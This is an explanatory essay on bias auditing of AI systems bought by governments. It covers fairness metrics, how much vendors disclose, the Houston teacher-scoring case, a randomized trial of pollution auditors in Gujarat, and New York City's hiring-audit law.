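# Bias audits of AI systems bought by governments, and the case for in-house capacity

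## What governments buy and what a bias audit checks

Public bodies use software to pick out benefit claims for investigation, match photographs against police files and answer residents' questions. A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system's outputs, errors or effects differ between groups of people, for example by sex, age or race, and by how much.

The public body that uses the system (the agency) is responsible for the results, but the company that sells or licenses the software (the vendor) usually designed it. So the officials with the legal duty to treat people fairly tend to know less about the system than the people selling it, and much of the practical difficulty in auditing comes from this difference in knowledge.

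### What agencies buy

Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another offence or wrongly claim money. Wisconsin bought one such score, COMPAS, from the company Northpointe and used it in criminal sentencing. COMPAS is a central example in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Mulligan and Bamberger's study of how American agencies acquire such software. Matching and ranking tools order people, for example job applicants by their fit for a vacancy. Face recognition compares a photograph with a database and returns likely matches. Chatbots and other language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt, have spread fastest recently. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), said that over three quarters of the largest federal agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according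 to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

In many of these uses a person makes the final decision, but the software is still in scope. *AI and Procurement* (Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition that covers any computation that aids or replaces a government judgement affecting people's opportunities, liberties or safety.

Partial American figures suggest that outside companies build, or help to build, most of the federal government's AI systems. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, examines the government's own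 inventory of more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025. Most entries don't identify the system's developer. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, contractors built or helped to build about 63% of all systems and 72% of those in full use.

Those percentages are based on less than half the inventory, which omits the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Some agencies also listed commercial products such as chatbots separately, so the contractor share may understate how much agencies buy. The evidence on local government is more limited. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and five of the cities had no capacity to build their own AI. The sample leaned towards large cities, and smaller ones probably depend on vendors even more.

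### One purchase, from need to renewal

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a county benefits office that pays housing support suspects that some claims contain errors and wants software to flag claims for its investigators to check.

The county starts by stating the need, though in practice the vendor may state it first. *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, distinguishes purchases that agencies direct from those that vendors drive. Sloane and colleagues warn that a vendor can create the perception of a need where the agency had none. Before it has any software to test, the county can begin its bias work by counting how often its own caseworkers investigate claimants from each group. Without that baseline, nobody will be able to tell later whether the software made matters better or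 worse.

Next the office writes a request for proposals, which describes the problem and invites companies to bid. This is the place to ask for error rates by group and to announce that finalists will be tested. Officials then score the bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten evaluators gave each vendor marks from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three candidates for a live demonstration. Vendors use such demonstrations to sell their products. In a bias test at the same stage, by contrast, the county would give each finalist the same batch of old claims, with the outcomes removed, and compare the results by group.

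The best time for the county to test is before it signs a contract, while it can still decline to buy the system. Cities tend to miss this chance. The cities in the study had to sign a contract before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated only after harms appeared in use.

The contract sets the price, the term and the support the vendor must provide. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered it had agreed to a maximum of five support calls. If the county wants to test the system after signing, it needs that right written into the contract.

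Then the software goes to work, and the audit can draw on real decisions instead of old files. The county should expect to repeat it, since vendors update their products and the mix of claimants shifts. Renewal brings the last good opening. For a few weeks the vendor wants something from the county again, and a fresh set of results by group gives officials a reason to extend, renegotiate or leave. (Plenty of purchases never follow this route, because cheap and free tools often skip the tender.)

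### What the auditor measures

Suppose the county's new system gives every claim a high or a low score, and investigators open a case on each high one. Being flagged therefore means being investigated. Later the county checks all the claims by hand. The counts are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High score, claim faulty | 50 | 100 |
| High score, claim correct | 50 | 100 |
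| Low score, claim faulty | 45 | 40 |
| Low score, claim correct | 855 | 760 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given outcome, here an investigation. It is 10% in Group A and 20% in Group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group. With Group A as the reference, Group B's impact ratio is 2.0. The concern is a ratio above 1 when the outcome is a burden, such as an investigation, and below 1 when it is something people want, such as a place on a shortlist.

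Selection rates don't measure whether the system was right, so the auditor also needs error rates. A false positive is a correct claim that is investigated anyway. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that are investigated, which is 5.5% in Group A (50 of 905) and 11.6% in Group B (100 of 860). A false negative is a faulty claim that the system misses. The false negative rate is the share of faulty claims that are missed, which is 47% in Group A (45 of 95) and 29% in Group B (40 of 140). People with correct claims are therefore about twice as likely to be investigated if they are in Group B, while the system misses faulty claims more often in Group A.

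A system is calibrated across groups if a given score implies the same likelihood that a claim is faulty, whichever group the claimant belongs to. This system is calibrated because, in both groups, half of the high-scoring claims and 5% of the low-scoring claims are faulty. A vendor could truthfully advertise this even though one group's false positive rate is twice the other's. When groups differ in the share of claims that are faulty, no imperfect score can equalise every measure.

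The table also shows how a bias audit differs from an ordinary accuracy test. The system is right on 1,765 of 2,000 claims, or 88%. An accuracy test can stop at that figure, but a bias audit begins by breaking it down by group.

The bottom half of the table calls for two cautions. First, investigators normally look only at flagged claims, so an agency that wants a false negative rate also has to check a random sample of unflagged ones. Second, the column that counts as truth may itself be biased. For example, makers of reoffending scores cannot observe reoffending directly, so they use re-arrest instead. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that re-arrest partly measures where police patrol. A score can therefore look well calibrated against arrests and still be unfair as a prediction of who commits crimes.

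Agencies sometimes assume that another check, usually a security review, has covered bias. In many of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, a security review was the only review AI received. City IT staff looked at resistance to data breaches, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing software. They did not typically ask whether the system measured what it was supposed to measure, or whether it would work on people unlike those in its training data. A system could pass such a review and still produce the results in the table above.

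An impact assessment is closer to a bias audit. It is a written account, normally from before deployment, of whom a system might harm and what the agency will do about it. It may recommend a bias audit, but it contains no measurements unless someone runs one. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact federal systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the safeguard information that OMB requires, which includes information on testing and impact assessments. Some of those agencies may have done the work without reporting it, but an outsider cannot tell whether they did.

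### Two meanings of "bias"

Since July 2025, "bias" has had a second meaning in US federal purchasing. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) objects to "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models and names diversity, equity and inclusion as among the most destructive. Its two principles require language models that agencies buy to be truthful on factual questions and politically neutral, with no partisan judgement built in unless the user asks for it or can readily see it.

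OMB's director turned the order into purchasing instructions that December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and allowed them to request the results of vendors' own bias evaluations. His example is a set of paired prompts on political topics, for comparing how a model handles opposing sides. He does not ask for error rates by race, sex or age. The Pentagon followed in October 2026 with template language for its own contracts, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

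Political slant and unequal outcomes between groups are largely unrelated senses of "bias". A language model that screens job applications could answer every political question evenhandedly and still rank women below equally qualified men. A face recognition system has no political views to test. Neither of the two principles forbids an agency to compare outcomes between groups, but an official who asks a vendor for "the bias evaluation" may well receive a test of political slant and accept it as sufficient. Contract wording can contribute to this confusion. In its new clause for AI purchases, the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, reserves a right to test language models for "bias" and also for "unsolicited ideological content", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Listing the two separately suggests that they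 differ. An agency would do better to name the groups it wants compared and the measure it wants used.

### Who tests, and how much they can see

In a first-party audit, the vendor tests its own product. In a second-party audit, the customer tests it, so an agency that uses its own staff is running a second-party audit. In a third-party audit, an organisation that neither built the system nor uses it does the testing. Either the vendor or the agency can hire and pay the third party.

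How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, but that can be enough to find a problem. Mulligan and Bamberger recount a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition product, to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of arrested people. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%, and Black and Latino members were over-represented among the errors. The testers used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99% or more for many police uses. The result therefore holds for the default setting a police department receives, but does not establish how large the disparity would be at 99%. An agency's own auditors should test at whatever threshold its staff will use.

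A deeper level of access covers the model's internals, either its formula or the numerical weights that a machine-learning system learned in training. With this access, an auditor can answer nearly every question about a simple points-based score, but far fewer about a large neural network, because even its designers may be unable to explain what the weights do. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to hand over weights.

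Design records are often more useful. They show what data the vendor trained on, which outcome the model predicts, who chose the cut-off and what earlier tests found. Their absence was central to the Wisconsin case, in which Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, partly over gender. The case reached the state's highest court, but the judges could not determine at any stage how the score used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated on the question. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs at 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail on how its developers had made it.

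An agency mostly needs its own case records and the system's outputs to find out whether groups fare differently. It may keep those case records in better order than the vendor does. It will usually need the design records to find out why the differences occur and what a repair would involve.

### When buying amounts to making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger think it is a serious mistake for an agency to treat all this as quality control and leave it to whoever built the software. Their argument begins with the discretion of a caseworker or a judge, who weighs cases one at a time within limits that legislators and senior officials have set. Software arrives with much of that weighing already done, including what counts as suspicious, which kind of error is worse, and how much certainty is enough. Once the agency switches it on, those choices apply to thousands of people. Officials who wrote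 the same choices into a rule would have to give the public reasons and often a chance to comment, but they don't have to do either when the choices come as part of a purchase.

The authors say that five parts of a system's design involve policy choices: the assumptions behind what it optimises, the outcome it predicts, the type of model, the training data, and the way staff must interact with it. Their best example concerns the first. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from accepting food stamps after a fraud-detection system flagged large purchases minutes apart, even-dollar totals and heavy spending by a few households within a month. The stores served mostly Muslim East African families. The women often shopped in groups, bought a lot at once because they lacked transport, and ordered meat by the dollar rather than the pound. They might spend $150 on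 a whole goat to freeze. The system treated departures from another population's shopping habits as signs of fraud. The authors say that choosing between one model for everyone and several is a policy decision, but no official seems to have recognised it as one.

The choice of model can matter as much. Dozens of police departments adopted PredPol, a tool that forecasts crime with equations for earthquake aftershocks. A department that uses it is relying on a theory of how crime spreads, which few departments are likely to have debated.

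The legal half of the argument rests on court cases about how agencies use numbers. In 1974 a federal appeals court held that the US parole board could not adopt a scoring formula as internal guidance, because the formula narrowed what its officials would consider. In 1996 another court rejected an informal memo that turned a requirement for "appropriate" animal fencing into a flat eight feet. In 1990 judges sent back a mine-safety decision because the agency had analysed how often carbon monoxide monitors would miss danger but ignored how often they would raise false alarms. A cut-off on a risk score resembles these cases because it is a number that narrows discretion and trades one kind of error against another.

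One objection is that federal law exempts contracts and internal management from the public-comment procedure. The Internal Revenue Service has described its own predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that needs no public input. Mulligan and Bamberger also concede that much software, such as that for supply chains or network security, makes no policy of the relevant kind. The exemption seems a better argument against their remedy than against their diagnosis, because a court might well excuse an agency from public comment, but the cut-off would still determine who faces an investigation.

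Having a human make the final decision matters less when that person faces consequences for disagreeing with the system. A judge who must justify on the record any departure from the system's score, and who will be blamed if a released defendant reoffends, is safer following the score.

If the argument is right, an agency cannot give reasons for a cut-off without knowing its error rates, and it cannot know whom those errors affect without a bias audit. This does not mean that each agency must employ its own auditors. Mulligan and Bamberger favour shared centres of expertise that serve many agencies, modelled on the federal government's in-house technology teams. Rubenstein, in *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*, accepts much of the diagnosis, including the worry that vendors' financial motives may diverge from the public's interests, but would address the problem through procurement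 law. He wants agencies to assess a system's risks, including bias, before buying it, and to make vendors compete on those risks.

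## What vendors disclose about bias and why they withhold the rest

Suppose the county benefits office now has bids from two vendors and wants to know how each product treats different groups of claimants. Each vendor is better placed to answer than the county, and may have seen its product used in other counties.

But vendors can lose business by answering honestly. The county pays once the software runs, even if it flags correct claims in one group at twice the rate of another. Claimants then lose time and perhaps their rent money, and the county deals with the complaints, but the vendor is little affected unless somebody sues it or the county declines to renew. A vendor that measures the gap and reports it may lose the sale to a competitor that reported nothing, and it has also produced a document that a claimant's lawyer could use. Even for a vendor acting in good faith, the safest course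 is never to run the comparison, because it can then say truthfully that it knows of no disparity.

### What a contract leaves open

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses a related problem, which is when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Its main example is private prisons. The paper assumes that contracts are incomplete, because the two sides can agree on a price and a basic service but cannot foresee and write down everything that matters. Whoever owns the facility decides whatever the contract leaves open.

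In the model, the person running the service can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality somewhat, or into improving quality. A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. If it improves quality, it has to persuade the government to pay extra, and by assumption the two sides split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for either change and gets at most half the net gain, and less if the government could carry out the idea without them.

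Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, c(e) the saving and b(e) the resulting loss of quality, all in dollars. Society does best when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where the last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the harm. The contractor ignores the harm and stops where c′(e) = 1, so it cuts too much. For effort i spent on quality, with a net benefit of β(i), the best point is β′(i) = 1, but the contractor stops too early, at ½β′(i) = 1.

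Invented figures can illustrate both effects. A vendor could spend $20,000 reworking its process to avoid collecting training records from small rural offices. This would save it $50,000 but do $40,000 of damage to claimants whom the system then misjudges. The vendor would gain $30,000, while the overall result would be a loss of $10,000. The same vendor could spend $40,000 on a correction worth $60,000 to the county, but it expects to bargain for only $30,000 of that benefit, so it doesn't make the correction. A public employee facing the same two choices would make neither change, which avoids the harmful cut but also forgoes the worthwhile correction.

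In this model, the private contractor is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. In-house provision is better when cost-cutting does nearly as much damage as it saves, provided that quality improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them. Hart and colleagues thought prisons nearly met these conditions. They describe a company called ESMOR, which won a contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey by underbidding a rival. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR could still fill guard posts with people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. The case for private contractors is stronger for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and badly wants the innovation that private firms have more reason to supply.

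An agency can't list in advance every way a system might treat people unequally. The vendor usually keeps control of the model and, unless the contract forbids it, can retrain the model or drop a test without asking the agency. The harm from unequal treatment falls on people other than the agency and the vendor.

Other assumptions in the model fit badly. Its government can see that quality has fallen but can't prove it to a court, whereas an agency often can't see it at all. The paper also assumes that the damage never exceeds the saving, which it describes as a substantive assumption. This looks doubtful where a vendor saves a few thousand dollars on testing and a system then wrongly cuts off people's benefits. In the vendor's favour, the contractor in the model has a single customer, while a software company may have hundreds over which to spread the cost of doing the work properly.

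The weapons case matters most to an agency deciding what to do. Like a missile's range, a false positive rate by group can be measured, so the county could write a ceiling into the contract and test against it. It would be harder to specify that the training data resemble local claimants, or that the software predicts the right outcome. The model therefore gives agencies no general reason to write their own software, but it does give them a reason to make as much of fairness as possible measurable, and someone then has to do the measuring. Even with officials on the premises, the immigration service did not do what it could to enforce its contract with ESMOR, which broke the terms on guard training outright.

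### What 39 completed forms contained

Many American agencies have tried to learn more about AI systems by asking vendors to describe them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, now has more than 600 public bodies as members. It publishes a form for vendors called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition.

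*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and some restricted, and on about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from agencies. Two researchers scored each FactSheet separately, then settled their differences. Their rubric, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, gives 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for a substantive answer.

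Vendors did best at explaining intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 forms scored a 3. On training data, 22 scored a 1. One of those vendors wrote that it had gathered its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used tens of thousands of images, without saying what they showed. Ten more scored a 2, typically for naming a type of record, such as old permit files from city departments, without naming the cities. The study's example of a 3 is a writing assistant whose maker explained that it trains on a random, anonymised sample of text from users of its free accounts. Even from this, a city couldn't tell whether those users resemble its own residents.

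The answers on performance were worse. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure without giving a figure for it. (One sentence in the paper counts 22 forms in this lowest-scoring group.) No form scored a 3. Vendors that gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, usually didn't say what it was based on, and none had used a publicly available dataset. Several answered the performance question with business benefits instead, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time.

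Kuehnert and colleagues scored evaluation in general and did not count how many vendors broke their results down by group. But 21 of the 39 vendors gave no performance figures on their forms, so at least that many gave agencies no error rates by race or sex to compare. One vendor wrote only that it managed bias through mandatory human review.

These vendors chose to join a coalition devoted to disclosure, so vendors outside it may well say less. But some of the products were permit checkers and office chatbots, where a lack of detail matters less than it would for a risk score. Vendors may also tell a serious buyer more in private than they will put on a searchable public form.

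### The reasons vendors give

Vendors said they withhold information mostly because of who else might read the form. Public-records laws, such as the federal Freedom of Information Act, let anyone request documents that an agency holds, and one vendor said that whatever it wrote could reach a competitor. Another said it would leave out its methods because they gave it an advantage over competitors. Vendors said the instructions they give their models and their fine-tuning methods were worth protecting. Small firms without legal departments were the most worried.

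Some vendors don't have the information. Many products that governments buy are built on another company's large language model, and the vendor may never have seen that model's training data. Several vendors described themselves as integrators and suggested that the form should just let them tick the name of the underlying model.

Vendors also treated the form as advertising, and the coalition gave them some reason to by posting completed forms in a searchable registry where customers shop. Agencies contributed to this too. One city finance official wanted to know only whether the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked.

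These reasons explain some omissions much better than others. A competitor could learn something from a vendor's fine-tuning methods, but knowing that a product's false positive rate is 5% for one group and 12% for another would help it very little in copying the product. The integrator's excuse is also limited, because a firm that can't inspect the underlying model can still run its own finished product on test cases and count the errors. The remaining reason is the ordinary commercial risk of publishing a bad number, where a vendor's interest conflicts with an agency's.

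Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless think agencies should keep the forms, because a FactSheet, though a poor evaluation, is a fairly good way to start a conversation. If a vendor says that humans review every output, for example, the agency can ask who they are and how often they overrule the system. One city privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it trusted that the city wasn't trying to trap it. The researchers advise the coalition not to base any quality certificate on the forms alone, and they expect agencies to also need independent audits, pilots or system testing.

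This seems right, but the evidence for the conversations is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes from interviews with coalition participants, who are already inclined to favor the coalition, and the study did not track whether follow-up questions produced better information or changed a purchase.

### Telling a plausible answer from a good one

A follow-up question is useful only if somebody at the agency can judge the reply. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, studied two checklists that officials complete before buying AI: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a set of guidelines from the World Economic Forum. They spoke to officials who had seen the checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard research lab to look for ways to follow the wording of the Forum's guidelines while defeating their purpose.

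The lab found that a vendor could withhold information mostly by reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor told to explain a score for cancer severity or reoffending might reply that the model is too complex. In many such applications a simple model is just as accurate, but a purchasing officer who doesn't know that may accept this answer. Or the vendor might supply the age, sex and race of the patients whose data was used to build a tool for prioritising vaccination. The officer could compare those with the local population without thinking to ask how many patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line.

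The Canadian directive requires testing for unintended bias in the data, but a vendor that offered equal accuracy across groups as proof of compliance would prove little. In the county's invented figures, accuracy was similar, at 90.5% in Group A and 86% in Group B, but the false positive rate was twice as high in Group B. Zick and colleagues give a harder example, in which a system allocates medical help by predicting how much care each patient will use, as a stand-in for how ill the patient is. The system may predict use accurately for every group and still give too little help to people who used little care in the past because they couldn't get it. No breakdown of the vendor's accuracy figures would reveal this, because the fault is in the choice of what to predict.

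The paper compares a checklist to the one a pilot runs through before take-off, which helps a trained pilot but does not enable a passenger to fly. It warns that without experts, an assessment may depend on whether the vendor gave a plausible answer instead of a satisfactory one. Someone with limited statistical training can compare accuracy between subgroups, the paper acknowledges, but few people know whether that comparison is enough and what to request next. Some of the governments interviewed for the paper had central units with this skill, though officials said it was hard to get other agencies to consult them.

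### Trade secrets and the Houston teachers

Sometimes a vendor refuses to disclose information by calling it a trade secret. Public-records laws offer little help because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* points out, they do not directly reach the private companies that supply AI to government. A citizen can request only what the agency has. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman sent requests to 42 agencies and, according to Kuehnert and colleagues, found that governments consistently lacked basic facts about their own systems, such as what data a model had learned from or which inputs it used. Vendors also fear that public-records laws will expose anything they give an agency, so they give it less, which leaves the agency with less to show anyone, including its own auditors.

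The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas gives the most detailed account of how vendor secrecy can affect people. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The model compares the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five ratings. For two years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

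SAS would not show its code to the teachers or to the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and had not hired anyone else to check them. It also conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score. The teachers' expert witness could not do so either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur, but it would not promptly correct a score even after someone had found a mistake in it.

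The teachers argued that nobody can contest a dismissal without a way to show that the score behind it is wrong. The judge found ample evidence for this point and let the case continue, although the district won part of its motion. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, quotes the opinion's remedy, which is to drop the policy when secret algorithms rule out minimum due process in high-stakes employment decisions. That remedy lets the vendor keep its algorithm secret but stops the agency from using it in this way.

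The two sides settled that October. According to the union's announcement, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss any teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That is the winning side's interpretation, but the district had already told the court that it had dropped its contract with SAS in 2016.

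The Houston case concerned fair procedure and doesn't establish a general right to inspect government software. The teachers' argument depended on their legally protected interest in their jobs. An applicant whom a ranking tool leaves off a shortlist would find that argument harder to make.

The teachers in the case also complained of bias. According to Education Week, they claimed that the method put those who taught English-language learners, or high-achieving students, at risk of lower scores. The district could have checked this without seeing any code by comparing average scores, since it had every teacher's score and knew whom each one taught. A trade-secret claim is therefore a much weaker obstacle to a bias audit than it first appears, at least until the audit finds a gap and someone needs to know the cause. Confidentiality terms in the contract can then let an auditor see the formula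 without publishing it.

### When vendors have reason to do better

Vendors have some advantages as testers. They know where the data came from and which earlier versions failed. They can also spread the cost. If a thorough test costs $200,000, a vendor with 100 customers can recover it by adding $2,000 to each contract, while 100 agencies testing separately would each pay the full $200,000. A vendor that can pool records from many customers may also have enough records from a small minority group to measure an error rate that no single county could estimate.

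This works better for faults that are the same everywhere, such as a face recognition model that handles some skin tones badly, than for faults that vary by place. Models tend to perform poorly on data that differ much from their training data, as Zick and colleagues note, so a good national result doesn't show how a product will treat claimants in one rural county. The vendor's test could reasonably come first and save the agency some work, but the agency would still need to run a smaller test on its own cases.

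Concern for their reputation might also keep vendors honest. Most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed said they would welcome more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set them apart from weaker rivals, and one had found that sharing more brought it more business. In principle, if buyers assumed that a missing error rate was a bad one, the vendor with the best figures would publish them, the next best would have to follow, and soon only the worst would withhold theirs. The 39 FactSheets suggest that buyers don't yet make that assumption. The coalition checks forms mainly for completeness, so a vague answer passes as easily as a good one.

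Hart and colleagues also expect competition to discipline private schools fairly well, because parents can judge a school and move their children. They expect it to work less well in hospitals, where patients often can't tell that someone has skimped on their care. Bias in government software is usually closer to the hospital case. A claimant who gets a letter from an investigator can't tell that people in another group get fewer of them, and the caseworker sees one file at a time. Campaigners could embarrass Amazon over Rekognition because they could use the product themselves, but outsiders normally can't use a system that runs only inside a benefits office. Some vendors pay an outside auditor to vouch for them, which creates other incentive problems.

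A vendor loses little business from even a visible failure if its customers can't leave. A county that has moved ten years of case files into one company's format may renew its contract no matter what it learns about the system's error rates. A vendor has the most reason to measure and publish those rates before the first contract, when several companies are competing for the sale and the county can ask for the rates and give no points for a blank answer.

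## Audits paid for by the company being checked

An outside auditor could measure the error rates that vendors leave off their disclosure forms. In most auditing markets, though, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Auditors may therefore lose customers by reporting bad news and gain them by being known as lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits of factories in India, where four economists worked with a regulator to change who paid the auditors, then checked what the auditors reported.

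### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the audit system that Gujarat's High Court set up in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

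Audits were so cheap that some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules in 2009 and 2010. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

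- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges that didn't compete for this work made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

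Near the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of factories under the old rules, which showed how honestly auditors normally reported. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

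The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, where the colleges found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases above ten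 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just over it.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody re-measures the pollution, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors can win customers by being known as lenient. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford the laboratory tests. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped on its own, but that before-and-after comparison was not part of the randomized design.

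In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecks, and it put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the trial for the 2015 reform.

### How far the result carries over to software

A vendor that hires its own bias auditor creates the same conflict of interest, but the figures from pollution audits should not be expected to carry over. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it, so a college could sample the same chimney and compare readings. A bias auditor has to choose the data, the groups and the cut-off score, and can use those choices to produce a flattering audit without falsifying any numbers. Repeating the arithmetic would not catch this, so a useful backcheck would also have to examine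 the choices.

In other respects software is easier to recheck than a factory's emissions, which change from week to week. A second team can run the same stored cases through the same version of a program, provided somebody has kept both. Changing auditors every year would probably work badly for complex systems, because each new auditor has to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues make this point about financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

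### New York City's hiring law

New York City created a market for bias audits with *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers certain software that employers, including city agencies, use in hiring and promotion. Employers must obtain an independent bias audit each year, post a summary on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the software.

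The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, comparing each group with the most successful one. If a tool shortlists 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

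Under the law, an auditor isn't independent if it has a financial stake in the company or in the audit's outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Most employers lease these tools from a vendor, so both the employer and the vendor benefit from a good result. Some vendors commission and publish audits themselves.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After follow-up checks, the researchers found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

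The students found no audit for 95% of employers, but those employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private, have sent its notices by email, or have posted everything somewhere the students didn't find. Outsiders can't tell which employers are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

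The definition of a covered tool makes this worse. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could lease the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Later work sometimes overlooks this problem, as when *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) gives the 5% as a share of "covered employers", although nobody knows how many employers are covered.

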